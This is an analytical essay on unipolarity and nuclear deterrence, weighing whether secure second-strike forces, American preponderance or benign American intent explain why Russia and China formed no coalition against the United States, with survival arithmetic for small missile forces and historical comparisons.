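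Monteiro answers that he never denied the build-up. He reserves the term "great power" for states that can sustain military operations outside their own region on a scale similar to the strongest state's, and China had not tried to reach that level. He writes that the world would still be unipolar even if the United States withdrew entirely from East Asia.

Christopher Layne, another of the reviewers, calls this definition a "theory-saver" and points out that it would exclude Prussia and Habsburg Austria from the great powers. Monteiro replies that definitions can be more or less useful but not right or wrong. That is fair, and his definition captures something real about American reach. But under it, China could drive American forces out of Asia without counting as having restored the balance. Finding out whether nuclear weapons make rising powers content with the status quo requires a stricter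 test.

### Can the effect of nuclear weapons depend on American strategy?

Layne argues that Monteiro applies nuclear deterrence inconsistently. In Monteiro's theory, fear of nuclear war keeps China from challenging a United States that accommodates its growth. Layne argues that the same fear should hold China back even if the United States were containing it, since a nuclear war would be just as terrible. He adds that containment would work slowly, if at all, and that a sensible target would try to delay a confrontation.

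Monteiro answers that the value of peace changes while the harm war would do stays the same. A state that is safe and growing richer has no reason to risk war, but a state that expects to decline in peacetime might have one. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it gives less support to the claim that a conventional build-up is a good response to containment. A bigger navy could help China keep its shipping lanes open, but it could not make foreign governments sell China advanced machinery.

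The reply also shows a limit of the nuclear explanation. If a state with a secure arsenal will balance once its economy is threatened, then its earlier decision not to balance must have depended on American economic policy as well as on its arsenal.

Layne's historical examples vary in strength. The Soviet Union competed hard with the United States between 1945 and 1949, but only the Americans had the bomb for most of that time, so the period is a poor test of what happens when both sides can retaliate. Both sides had nuclear weapons in the border clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. These clashes stayed limited, which fits the view that nuclear weapons protect a state's existence and little else. Layne's best example is the conventional arms race that the superpowers kept up after each could destroy the other. Monteiro does not address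 it in his reply. He could say that each superpower was trying to revise the status quo in the other's region, but then the condition for restraint may seldom hold between rivals.

Russia is a harder case for the theory than Layne or Monteiro allows. Layne cites its opposition to NATO's eastward expansion as evidence that Moscow did not trust its nuclear forces to keep it safe. Monteiro replies that he would expect this opposition, because NATO was changing the status quo in Russia's region. But then one might also expect Russia to have balanced in the 1990s. The third reviewer, Jeffrey Taliaferro, summarizes Monteiro as saying that the United States pursued offensive dominance in Europe in that decade, yet Russia protested without building up its forces. Monteiro's predictions concern powers with growing economies, and the Russian economy had collapsed. So although Russia had by far the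 largest nuclear arsenal of any state that might have joined a coalition against the United States, on Monteiro's terms its restraint in the 1990s seems to have come from weakness.

Layne gives a similar account of China. He argues that in the 1990s China had no other great power to ally with, so it could counter the United States only by growing stronger itself. He quotes Goldstein, who wrote that Beijing worried about American power but had no potential ally as powerful as the United States.

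Taliaferro has fewer doubts about deterrence. He agrees that even a rudimentary arsenal guarantees a state's survival, but he finds it strange that Monteiro ranks North Korea, with its ruined economy, above Germany and Japan. Monteiro concedes that his dividing line is arbitrary but says it worked best for his purposes.

Taliaferro's other criticism remains convincing. He notes that the durability of the American lead depends on American strategy, but argues that Monteiro does not adequately explain why that strategy changes, because he leaves out domestic politics. Monteiro replies that a unipole weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each strategy, and that the September 11, 2001 attacks changed this calculation in the Middle East. He still welcomes Taliaferro's point as a friendly amendment.

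### Chinese restraint since 2015

Monteiro thought the United States would most likely keep accommodating the growth of other powers in the coming decades. This forecast has failed. The United States imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and in October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These measures left most trade in place but come close to what Monteiro meant by containment.

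Monteiro also forecast that China would remain restrained as long as the United States accommodated its growth and left the status quo in East Asia alone. China has become less restrained. It opened its first overseas military base, in Djibouti, in 2017, and its third aircraft carrier entered service in November 2025. Its official defense budget roughly doubled between 2015 and 2025, although its economy grew about as fast. Its nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2013, so Chinese leaders apparently no longer think that the small arsenal Monteiro described is enough.

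A defender of the theory can say that Monteiro predicted this, because the United States broke the condition first, but the dates only partly support that defense. Beckley's 170 percent rise in the defense budget came before 2015, and the base in Djibouti opened before the tariffs. Warships take many years to plan and build, so some of the ships that joined the fleet after 2018 must have resulted from earlier decisions.

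A defender of the theory might then date the American shift earlier. Layne described the Obama administration's policy as a mixture of containment and engagement, because it strengthened the American military position in Asia while helping China grow. But Monteiro described policy in the same years as accommodation. If scholars can classify the same policy either way after seeing how China behaved, the theory fits almost any outcome.

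The question is still open by Monteiro's own standard. In 2015, he wrote that even the most pessimistic observers of American decline did not expect China to match American power projection for at least another two decades. China still has far fewer aircraft carriers and overseas bases than the United States, so he could reasonably say that China has not yet attempted a global challenge.

The theory of deterrence that Monteiro built on has meanwhile drawn heavier criticism. Avey (2023) counts four books since 2020 that challenge its core tenets, by Mark Bell, Francis Gavin, Brendan Green, and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. China has kept adding conventional and nuclear forces well beyond the point at which Monteiro thought it was safe, which gives these skeptics some support.

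This build-up is internal balancing, however, and it is stronger evidence against Monteiro's claim that secure nuclear powers can stop arming than against his claim that they have little need of allies. China has moved closer to Russia without signing a mutual defense treaty with it. But a government that doubted its arsenal, and trusted its own arms production more than any foreign promise, would behave in much the same way.

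## How survivable the Russian and Chinese arsenals were

The substitution argument assumes that Russia and China could have retaliated after an American first strike, which scholars have questioned for both countries. In 2006, two American scholars calculated that a surprise attack might disarm Russia completely. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang later concluded that China's ability to retaliate had never been assured.

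### A modelled surprise attack on Russia

Lieber and Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the United States was on the verge of nuclear primacy, meaning it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved since the Cold War, while Russia's force had decayed and China had modernized its own very slowly.

Lieber and Press supported the claim with a nuclear exchange model. In such a model, analysts list the targets, assign warheads to each, and use the warheads' accuracy, explosive power and reliability to estimate what would survive. Lieber and Press assigned 2,890 American warheads to 799 Russian targets, about 3.6 per target. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, stressed in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that they counted a strike as successful only if it destroyed every Russian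 strategic launcher. He wrote that the argument looked convincing "at first".

The result depended largely on what Lieber and Press assumed. In their scenario, Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons and its bombers were on a few airfields. American forces were at full readiness, but Russia had not noticed their preparations. Russia's leaders fired nothing before the first warheads landed, because Lieber and Press judged that the country's early-warning system would probably not give them enough time. They wrote that an American strike would still probably fail against a Russian force already on alert.

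*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues 2007) replied in three letters. James Wirtz, who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, wrote the one that dealt most closely with the model. He argued that its assumptions determined its result in advance. He noted that if Russia had the same advantages, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving. He also doubted that an American president would ever have both the opportunity and a motive to attack Russia. Russian forces might be exposed in calm times, when a president would have no reason to attack them. A crisis might give a president a reason, but by then Russia would probably have sent some submarines to sea and some missile trucks into the forest.

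Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not usually leave themselves open to surprise attack, least of all Russia, which Germany had caught unprepared in June 1941. They added that dispersal might not protect Russia for much longer, since its submarine crews rarely went on patrol and were losing the skills to evade American trackers. They had also tested how much the result changed if warheads were less accurate and less reliable. But these tests do not answer Wirtz's objection, because even a perfect warhead is useless against a submarine that has left port.

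The number of targets also makes the attack harder. If the hits are independent, an attacker who wants a 90 percent chance of destroying all 799 targets needs about a 99.99 percent chance against each one. That may be realistic for an airfield or a submarine pier, but it is much harder for a hardened silo. Any weapons that survived could be used in retaliation. Wirtz cited an older estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many people as possible, could promptly kill between 25 million and 66 million people in the United States. Even if Russia had no long-range weapons left, it could have used hundreds of shorter-range ones against American allies in Europe and Japan.

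Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that Russian commentators found the thesis's logic flawed and its method questionable, and thought it irresponsible to publish. But the government took the American improvements seriously. Vladimir Putin vowed to raise defense spending, and other officials called for faster production of Russia's newest intercontinental missiles. They proposed to address a possible weakness in their deterrent by building more weapons, which is internal balancing, rather than by seeking allies.

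The model also represents Russia near its weakest. By Hans Kristensen's count, based on U.S. Navy data, Russian missile submarines made no deterrent patrols in 2002. A decade earlier, when balance-of-power theorists first expected a coalition, Russia still had most of the Soviet arsenal. It is therefore reasonably safe to assume that Russia had a secure second strike in the 1990s, provided its leaders would have had some warning.

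### The survival arithmetic of a small force

China had far fewer weapons to lose. In 2000 about 20 of its missiles could reach the mainland United States, and all of them stood in silos. Suppose that an attack destroys each of N weapons with chance p, and that each hit or miss is independent of the others. Then

expected number of survivors = N(1 − p)

chance that none survives = p^N

If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and each warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying it, then p, the chance that a silo is destroyed, is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. With 20 silos, 1.8 missiles should survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.91 to the power of 20, or about 15 percent. The table shows how quickly these results change with the size of the force and the quality of the attack.

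| Silos attacked | Chance of destroying each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 9 | less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 320 | 0.91 | 29 | practically zero |
| 320 | 0.99 | 3.2 | 4% |

Whether a first strike would probably destroy all of a force of 20 weapons depends on whether p, the chance of destroying each one, is nearer 0.9 or 0.99. Nobody can measure p without fighting the war, and an American planner in 2000 could have believed either figure.

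Treating each missile's survival as independent is also a strong assumption. A fault in one type of fuze might cause many warheads to fail together, and one good set of satellite pictures might reveal every silo. In the extreme case, a single cause would determine the outcome for all 20 missiles, and the attack would have a 91 percent chance of destroying every one, instead of 15 percent, and a 9 percent chance of destroying none. The expected number of survivors would still be 1.8.

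Secrecy helps protect an arsenal because an attacker cannot target a missile it does not know about. If there is a 30 percent chance that China has hidden at least one missile, an attack that destroys every known silo has only a 70 percent chance of disarming China.

Finally, a missile that survives still has to be fired and to work. If each surviving missile has an even chance of reaching its target, the chance that none arrives rises from 15 to about 40 percent, so R, the chance of retaliation in the earlier inequality R × D > G, is about 0.6. That is well above the 0.1 at which the attacker broke even in the invented example. But D, the damage, would also be smaller, because one or two missiles can destroy one or two cities, not a whole country.

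### Whether a 15 percent chance would tempt anyone

Tom Sauer, a Belgian political scientist and another critic in the 2007 exchange, thought that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter. He could hardly imagine a threat to American interests serious enough to justify losing a major city. Wirtz wrote that even a remote possibility of retaliation would stop all but the most reckless leaders.

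In their reply to Lantis and colleagues, Lieber and Press called this too optimistic. They argued that Germany risked far more than one city in 1914 and again in 1941, and that Japan attacked a country with several times its economic output. These examples are weaker than they seem, because Lieber and Press judge the risks by the wars' eventual losses. The German government of 1914 did not expect two million dead, whereas a government that attacks a nuclear power can see the possible damage in advance.

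Their evidence from the 1950s is stronger. American strategy then called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent. American leaders thought they could probably win without suffering retaliation at home, and they accepted the risk that they were wrong. They changed their plans only when they concluded that some Soviet weapons would survive and destroy several American cities. By that standard, an expected 1.8 surviving missiles might not have been enough to deter them.

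However, these leaders planned to strike only if they thought a terrible war was about to begin anyway. In that case, an attack would not need to destroy every missile. If American leaders had been convinced that China was about to fire its 20 missiles, an attack with p = 0.91 would have cut the expected number from 20 to 1.8 and saved many cities. Strategists call this damage limitation, which Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe as fundamentally different from deterrence. They ask whether the United States should preserve its ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force. American officials had avoided telling Beijing whether they accepted mutual vulnerability, and Chinese experts took this as a bad sign.

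A 15 percent chance of destroying every missile would probably not tempt a government that was at peace and hoping for some gain, because it would face an 85 percent chance of leaving at least one intact. The same odds might tempt a government that already expected a nuclear war. The peacetime case matters more for whether China needed allies, because alliances take years to build and governments mostly decide on them in peacetime.

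### The Chinese case for first-strike uncertainty

China's leaders accepted this kind of doubt for decades. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros (2010) find it puzzling that China kept a small and arguably highly vulnerable force for more than thirty years and modernized it only slowly. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) explains this by what Chinese leaders wanted from nuclear weapons. Marshal Nie Rongzhen asked only for a "rudimentary" means of striking back, and Deng Xiaoping said in 1983 that China's nuclear weapons were, in the long run, just symbolic.

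Wu describes four ways to make retaliation certain even after an attack without warning. A state can build so many weapons that some must survive, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea, hold silo missiles ready for launch on warning, or keep mobile missiles constantly moving at random. China did none of these. It had roughly 240 warheads when he wrote. Wu shows that it lacked the material for the thousands of hidden warheads that a few analysts claimed it had, which would have made its deterrent much safer. Its 1.8 tons of plutonium were enough for about 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and its 16 tons of enriched uranium for about 640 at 25 kilograms each. Allowing for a reserve of half, he estimates 200 to 300 warheads.

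China relied instead on hiding its weapons. In peacetime its mobile missiles stayed in underground facilities. If China learned that another state was preparing a nuclear attack, crews would drive them to camouflaged sites and from there to launch points. Crews could also wait underground until the attack was over and then roll the missiles out. The United States and Russia exchanged the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties, but China disguised its own because, in the Chinese view, a silo deters less when its location is known.

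This system had weaknesses. A launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, had five trucks besides the launcher, which made the group easier to spot. Crews could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, and an attacker could trap the missiles by collapsing the tunnel entrances. The warheads were stored elsewhere, and according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020), experts believe China would raise the alert level only in a crisis. Wu thinks Chinese leaders accepted the extra risk because they put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability.

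Even so, hidden launchers are hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu reports no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. He warns against relying too much on this example, since American intelligence agencies watch China's missiles far more closely than they watched Iraq's.

Wu disagrees with both sides of the American debate. In his view, Lieber and Press unreasonably assume that the United States has perfect intelligence, while Avery Goldstein, who argued that even vulnerable arsenals deter, is too confident that any doubt is enough to deter an attacker. Against Goldstein, Wu notes that the Soviet Union made a nuclear threat against China during their 1969 border conflict, despite a small risk of retaliation. China had tested a bomb five years earlier and could in theory have sent a bomber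 to Moscow on a one-way mission. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* also rejects the claim that Chinese weapons deterred a Soviet nuclear attack that year, because China's capability was then very weak.

Wu uses the beliefs of leaders on each side to judge when China became able to deter an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union began to believe China had some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of 2,650 kilometers. Chinese leaders were not confident of this ability until the mid-1980s, when their missile troops could launch on their own. They knew how poorly their forces worked, while foreign governments had to assume that a deployed missile was ready to fire. A weak nuclear state can benefit from this difference because deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of its ability to retaliate.

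*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified exchange model to test China's force against three attacks: by the Soviet Union in 1984, and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. In 1984, China's medium-range missiles could reach Soviet territory but took a long time to prepare. In 2000, only its liquid-fueled silo missiles could reach the American mainland. By 2010, it also had some solid-fueled DF-31A missiles on trucks that could not leave the roads. Wu found retaliation far from assured in all three cases, and concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, he said the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength.

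### Russian and Chinese forces since 2006

Sauer predicted that neither Russia nor China would do much to close the gap with the United States, because neither felt threatened and both needed only a few weapons. Lieber and Press expected both countries to expand and modernize their arsenals and keep them at higher readiness. Lieber and Press have proved mostly right, although China took well over a decade to begin its main expansion.

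Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era land-based missiles with newer ones, many of them mobile. Eight Borei-class submarines entered service between 2013 and 2025. Russia also has new radars and satellites to detect an attack, and new weapons designed to get past missile defenses. The surprise attack that Lieber and Press modelled would therefore be much less likely to succeed today.

Russia's bombers are still exposed. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that its agents had smuggled nearby in trucks. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. A country with no nuclear weapons had damaged part of a nuclear arsenal with cheap equipment. Albert Wohlstetter had warned in the 1950s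 that an obsolete bomber might do much the same. But Russia relies mainly on land-based missiles and submarines for retaliation, so the attack did little to weaken its ability to strike back. It matters more as evidence of the danger to anything parked in a known place, including missile trucks in their garrisons.

China has changed its arsenal more than Russia has. *China and Nuclear Weapons* (Talmadge, 2019) still described China's arsenal as relatively small and its improvements as largely a matter of survivability. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back at a first strike* (Liu, 2020), a former senior colonel told the South China Morning Post that two decades of work on land and at sea had ensured that China could retaliate. In the summer of 2021, independent researchers found three large fields of new missile silos on commercial satellite images of northern and western China.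 The fields hold about 320 silos, compared with about 20 in all of China in 2000.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) judged that China was on course to match the quality of the American arsenal and to gain a truly secure second strike. The number of Chinese warheads has grown faster than some forecasters expected. In 2022, the Center for a New American Security projected that China would have between 620 and 1,250 warheads by 2030, and China had already reached the lower figure by the start of 2026. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* put the American lead at roughly 11 to 1 in 2022, and by 2026 it had fallen to about 6 to 1.

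The silos improve China's chances of keeping some missiles after a first strike, even if many silos are empty. The Pentagon estimated in late 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the 320. An attacker that does not know which ones are loaded has to target them all. At two warheads per silo, that takes 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States keeps deployed. Even if only 100 silos are loaded, about nine missiles should survive an attack that has a 91 percent chance of destroying each silo.

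But these silos are visible from space, so China now relies less on secrecy and more on numbers. It is also building the sensors it would need to launch on warning. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) suggested in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that growing American capabilities might push China either to expand its force or to adopt a launch-on-warning posture, and it appears to be doing both. The Pentagon believes that China's six missile submarines have been on near-continuous patrol since about 2021, whereas the single submarine of the previous generation never patrolled. But American naval intelligence judged the newer type noisy in 2009, so it may not be hard to follow.

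### China's restraint when its deterrent was doubtful

Chinese retaliation was therefore far from assured in 2000, when the American lead was near its greatest. China also worried about American power in those years. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, lists incidents that made China feel insecure, including the American intervention in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Yet China sought no military coalition against the United States. Either Chinese leaders felt safe from attack because the United States could not be sure of escaping retaliation, or something other than their nuclear weapons explains their restraint.

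Wu's dates favor the first possibility. If Chinese leaders became confident in their deterrent in the mid-1980s, they entered the unipolar period believing it worked, whatever a model might later show. The 1969 crisis also fits, since Mao turned to the United States for help against the Soviet Union when Soviet leaders did not yet take China's arsenal seriously. In the 1990s, with a better arsenal, China made no comparable move toward another great power. But a difference in the threat could also explain the contrast, because the Soviet Union had fought China on their shared border and massed troops there, and the United States did neither.

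Wu's reasoning is also circular, because it uses China's small arsenal as part of the evidence that China needed little to feel safe. China might equally have built few weapons because it was poor, because its engineers were struggling, or because its leaders did not expect an American nuclear attack. The small arsenal alone therefore does not show that China's leaders trusted deterrence.

Russia's second-strike force in the 1990s was much more secure than China's. If security against a first strike determines how much a state wants allies, China should have wanted them more than Russia did. Yet neither country formed a coalition against the United States. Both arsenals may have been secure enough to make allies unnecessary, but the same outcome would be expected if survivability had made no difference.

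China's recent nuclear build-up makes it harder to believe that its leaders were ever fully content with uncertain retaliation. They may have become more afraid of the United States, or they may have become able to afford the safer deterrent they had long wanted. If they had wanted it all along, they went without both the missiles and the allies that could have made them more secure in the 1990s, and nuclear deterrence explains less of China's restraint than of Russia's.

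## Telling the nuclear explanation apart from its rivals

In the 1990s, Russia and China had nuclear weapons, the American lead was enormous, and Washington was not trying to conquer either country. The nuclear, preponderance and benign-intent explanations therefore all fit the fact that no coalition formed, and further years without one do not help distinguish them. Better evidence comes from cases where one of these conditions held and another did not.

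### What each explanation implies

| | Nuclear explanation | Preponderance explanation | Benign-intent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who abstains from a coalition | States with a secure second strike, even if they fear the United States | Every state, with or without nuclear weapons, because no feasible coalition could catch up | States that do not feel threatened by the United States, with or without nuclear weapons |
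| What form any balancing takes | Internal: protecting or enlarging nuclear forces, plus some conventional arms for local disputes | Little of any kind, and some states side with the United States | None by states that feel safe; arms and alliances by those that feel threatened |
| What would make balancing return | A threat to the survival of nuclear arsenals | A narrower power gap | More threatening American conduct |

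The preponderance column needs explaining because a growing power usually alarms its neighbors. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), describes three stages. At first, a weak state becomes safer as it grows stronger, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. Past a certain point, more power makes it less safe, because its allies desert it and its opponents mobilize. If it grows stronger still, no group of states can defeat it, and the others have to "bandwagon", or side with it. If the United States had reached the last stage by the 1990s, a relative decline would return it to the stage where others balance against it.

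Fiammenghi also complains that realists cannot be proved wrong, because one version of their theory explains balancing and another explains its absence. Supporters of the three explanations can avoid this problem only by naming in advance the change that should bring balancing back. Even then, some changes would fit two explanations. If the United States deployed weapons that could destroy most of China's missiles, it would both threaten China's arsenal and look more hostile. If a coalition formed in response, observers could not tell from that alone whether the threat to the arsenal or the apparent hostility had mattered.

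### States without nuclear weapons

After 1991, Germany and Japan had two of the world's largest economies and no nuclear weapons. If states without arsenals need allies against the strongest power, Germany and Japan had more reason than Russia or China to seek them. Instead, they stayed allied with the United States. Japan has not built a bomb either, although the Cato Institute notes that it has the latent capability to do so.

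A defender of the nuclear explanation can answer that Germany and Japan were protected by American extended deterrence. They were, but a government accepts another state's nuclear protection only if it doesn't expect that state to attack. The answer therefore relies on the benign-intent explanation, which accounts for both countries on its own. Preponderance is also consistent with their behavior, since neither could have caught up with the United States. But both helped pay for American bases, which they would have had little reason to do if they simply thought resistance was hopeless.

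Diplomatic opposition did not depend on nuclear weapons either. In early 2003, nuclear-armed France and Russia joined with non-nuclear Germany to oppose the invasion of Iraq. Britain, also nuclear-armed, took part in the invasion, and non-nuclear Japan supported it.

The preponderance explanation has more trouble with weak states hostile to Washington. In the roundtable by Wohlforth and colleagues, Jeffrey Taliaferro argues that realists spent twenty-five years looking for balancing among the major powers, when the states that balanced were Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The American lead over these three was far greater than its lead over China. If a hopeless gap discourages resistance, they should have given up first. Yet North Korea built a bomb, Iran enriched uranium, and Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years. All three feared an American attack and began the period without nuclear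 weapons to deter one, so their behavior fits both the nuclear and the benign-intent explanations. They did not form a military coalition, but their combined forces would have been far too weak to protect them.

### China in the 1990s and Russia after 2002

China had good reason to want allies in the 1990s, because its nuclear deterrent was doubtful and it had a serious dispute with the United States over Taiwan. In April 1996, a month after the Taiwan Strait crisis ended, the Chinese and Russian presidents declared a "strategic partnership", but neither country promised to fight for the other. Even without an alliance, China bought Russian fighters, submarines and destroyers during the decade, which gave it modern weapons it could not yet build.

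Each explanation can account for part of this record, so China in the 1990s cannot show which one is right. The timing of the partnership suggests that American conduct mattered. The purchases were useful mainly for a fight near China's coast, which is the kind of local balancing the nuclear explanation allows. The preponderance explanation also fits, because at market exchange rates China's economy in 1995 was only about a tenth as large as the American one.

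Russia after 2002 looks like a better test, because all three conditions began to change. In June 2002, the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, and such defenses might one day weaken Russian retaliation. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, and in 2004 NATO admitted the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Russia's economy grew by roughly 7 percent a year from 1999 to 2008. By any of the three explanations, Russia had more reason to balance than before.

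Russia did balance, but mostly alone. It modernized its nuclear missiles and later its army, which it used against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine from 2014, but it signed no mutual defense treaty with China. Its first reaction to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is some evidence for the nuclear explanation. When Washington announced the decision in December 2001, Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, as a leader who trusted his missiles would. However, he also had a diplomatic reason to stay calm, because he was seeking good relations with Washington after the September 11 attacks. By his Munich speech in February 2007, he was criticizing NATO enlargement, American uses of force and planned missile defenses together, and from then on the causes of Russian hostility are very hard to separate.

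Russia signed a new mutual defense treaty in June 2024 with North Korea, which supplied shells and later soldiers for the war against Ukraine. Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons could not provide either. The treaty fits the view that nuclear-armed states still want allies when fighting a long conventional war, but it is poor evidence about whether they need allies to survive.

### Alliances between nuclear powers during the Cold War

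By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could both retaliate after any attack, yet both kept large alliances until the Cold War ended. One reason is that the superpowers were protecting their allies more than relying on them. In the roundtable, Monteiro cites the Harmon Committee, which studied the likely effects of an American atomic attack on the Soviet Union. In May 1949, a month after NATO was founded, the committee reported that the attack would not seriously impair Soviet forces' ability to advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. So even if nuclear weapons protected American cities, holding Western Europe would take troops and bases there.

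This does not explain why Britain and France stayed in NATO after they had their own nuclear arsenals. Like Russia and China after 1991, they faced a state with much stronger conventional forces. France withdrew its forces from NATO's joint military command in 1966, two years after its first nuclear bombers entered service, but it never left the alliance. Nuclear weapons may therefore have made France more independent without ending its need for a coalition.

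Since all four countries had nuclear weapons, other differences must explain why Britain and France stayed in a coalition while Russia and China never formed one. The Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Germany, whereas the United States is an ocean away from Russia's main cities and from China. Britain and France also had an ally that was about as strong as their enemy and paid much of the cost of defending them. Russia and China could find no such ally after 1991. The difference in distance supports an explanation based on threat, while the lack of a strong ally supports one based on preponderance.

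The comparison is imperfect, because staying in an alliance is easier than founding one. NATO was formed before Britain or France had tested a bomb, and their governments might have hesitated to create it if they had already felt safe. Still, if a second-strike capability were enough to make allies unnecessary, Britain and France should have seen much less value in keeping theirs.

### Leading sea powers before nuclear weapons

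History before 1945 shows whether a dominant state could escape a hostile coalition when no one had nuclear weapons. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) argue that the lack of a coalition against the United States seems puzzling only because scholars have wrongly applied a pattern from continental Europe to the whole world.

They attribute the difference to what land and sea powers want. A state with the strongest army in Europe could conquer its neighbors and add their resources to its own, whereas a leading sea power was more interested in access to markets than in taking territory from other great powers. For example, Britain's navy had no equal after the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, but Austria, Prussia and Russia repeatedly allied with Britain against Napoleon, whose armies could reach their capitals.

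Levy and Thompson tested this argument on five centuries of alliances. They measured power in the global system by the concentration of naval strength. Thompson had already written on that subject with George Modelski, in a 1988 book that compared the leading navies from 1494 to 1993 by their major warships. Levy and Thompson examined how often great powers formed coalitions against the leading sea power, how large those coalitions were, and how often states allied with the leader instead. They did not count a state that only built more ships as balancing. The question about the United States after 1991 likewise concerns the absence of a coalition, not of an arms build-up.

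They found that coalitions against a dominant state were frequent in Europe but much less so in the global system. When sea power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. States also formed alliances with the leading sea power more often than against it, and those alliances were larger. In an earlier conference paper, *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), Levy and Thompson reported that even in Europe, great powers balanced systematically only against land powers that were close to hegemony.

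These results contradict what Layne calls the "seemingly ironclad rule" that states seeking hegemony provoke other great powers to balance against them. They also show that a leading sea power could escape a coalition without nuclear weapons. But they do not show which of the other two explanations, benign intent or preponderance, is right. Limited ambitions at sea are a form of benign intent, while the preponderance explanation implies the observed decline in coalitions as power becomes more concentrated.

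Coalitions against the leading naval power may also have been rare for another reason. Naval leads were often largest just after a general war that the leader had won with the help of allies. Those alliances might have lasted for a time because the partners still feared the defeated state. If so, that fear, rather than the leader's naval strength, kept them from turning against it. Such coalitions did sometimes form, as when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain, then the leading naval power, during the American War of Independence.

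Whether the United States belongs with the sea powers is also debatable. Monteiro wrote in 2014 that it had access to more than 1,000 military facilities in over 140 countries, with more than 200,000 personnel stationed at them. In 2003 it sent an army to overthrow the government of Iraq. A navy that can deliver a large army to another continent might reasonably frighten states there. David Blagden disputed Levy and Thompson's argument in a 2011 exchange in the journal International Security, and they defended it. One can defend their classification by noting that most American bases are in countries whose governments want them, and that the United States has not tried to conquer another great power. This defense is fairly strong for Russia and China, but less so for weaker states that the United States might invade.

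### Whether the American lead was too large to challenge

Monteiro thinks American preponderance cannot explain why China did not balance. As he describes it, the preponderance argument holds that the power gap made balancing too inefficient, costly and hard to coordinate to make sense. He replies that earlier states mounted major military challenges from comparable positions. The Soviet Union, for example, competed with the United States for four decades from a weaker economic position than China's in 2015. China could therefore have afforded a challenge, so something else must explain why it did not attempt one.

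In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that China's position differs from that of earlier rising powers. China is far behind the United States in technology, and the American military advantage is much larger than those of past leading states over their challengers. It has also become harder to turn wealth into military power. Germany had a small army when Hitler took office, yet it conquered France seven years later. Modern submarines and fighter aircraft require engineers, specialized factories and experienced crews, which can take decades to develop. According to a Cato Institute critique, China's technological lag is a much smaller obstacle to great-power status than Brooks and Wohlforth claim.

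Monteiro's own figures support Brooks and Wohlforth on the size of the military gap. He recounts that Victorian Britain tried to keep its navy as strong as the next two combined. By a 2005 estimate he cites, the American fleet was larger than all seventeen other ocean-going war fleets combined. He also put American spending on military research at about 80 percent of China's entire defense budget. His argument is stronger on economic capacity, since a country with an economy as large as China's can choose to start closing even a very wide military gap.

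But this debate is about whether China could catch up alone, which is not quite the same as whether it would join a coalition. If building advanced weapons alone takes decades, allies who already have them should be more valuable. Russia had the weapons designs and China had the money, and they combined these through arms sales without becoming allies. The difficulty of internal balancing therefore cannot by itself explain why external balancing did not occur. The preponderance explanation can account for that only if Russia and China would have been too weak even together.

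In the early unipolar period, Russia and China were probably too weak to balance against the United States. In 2006, each spent less on its military than Britain did. Even if both had matched Britain, together they would have spent less than a quarter as much as the United States. These figures probably understate what Russia and China could buy, since soldiers and many weapons cost less there. A defensive coalition also does not need to equal American power everywhere. Even so, the two countries could not have come close to restoring a global balance within a few years.

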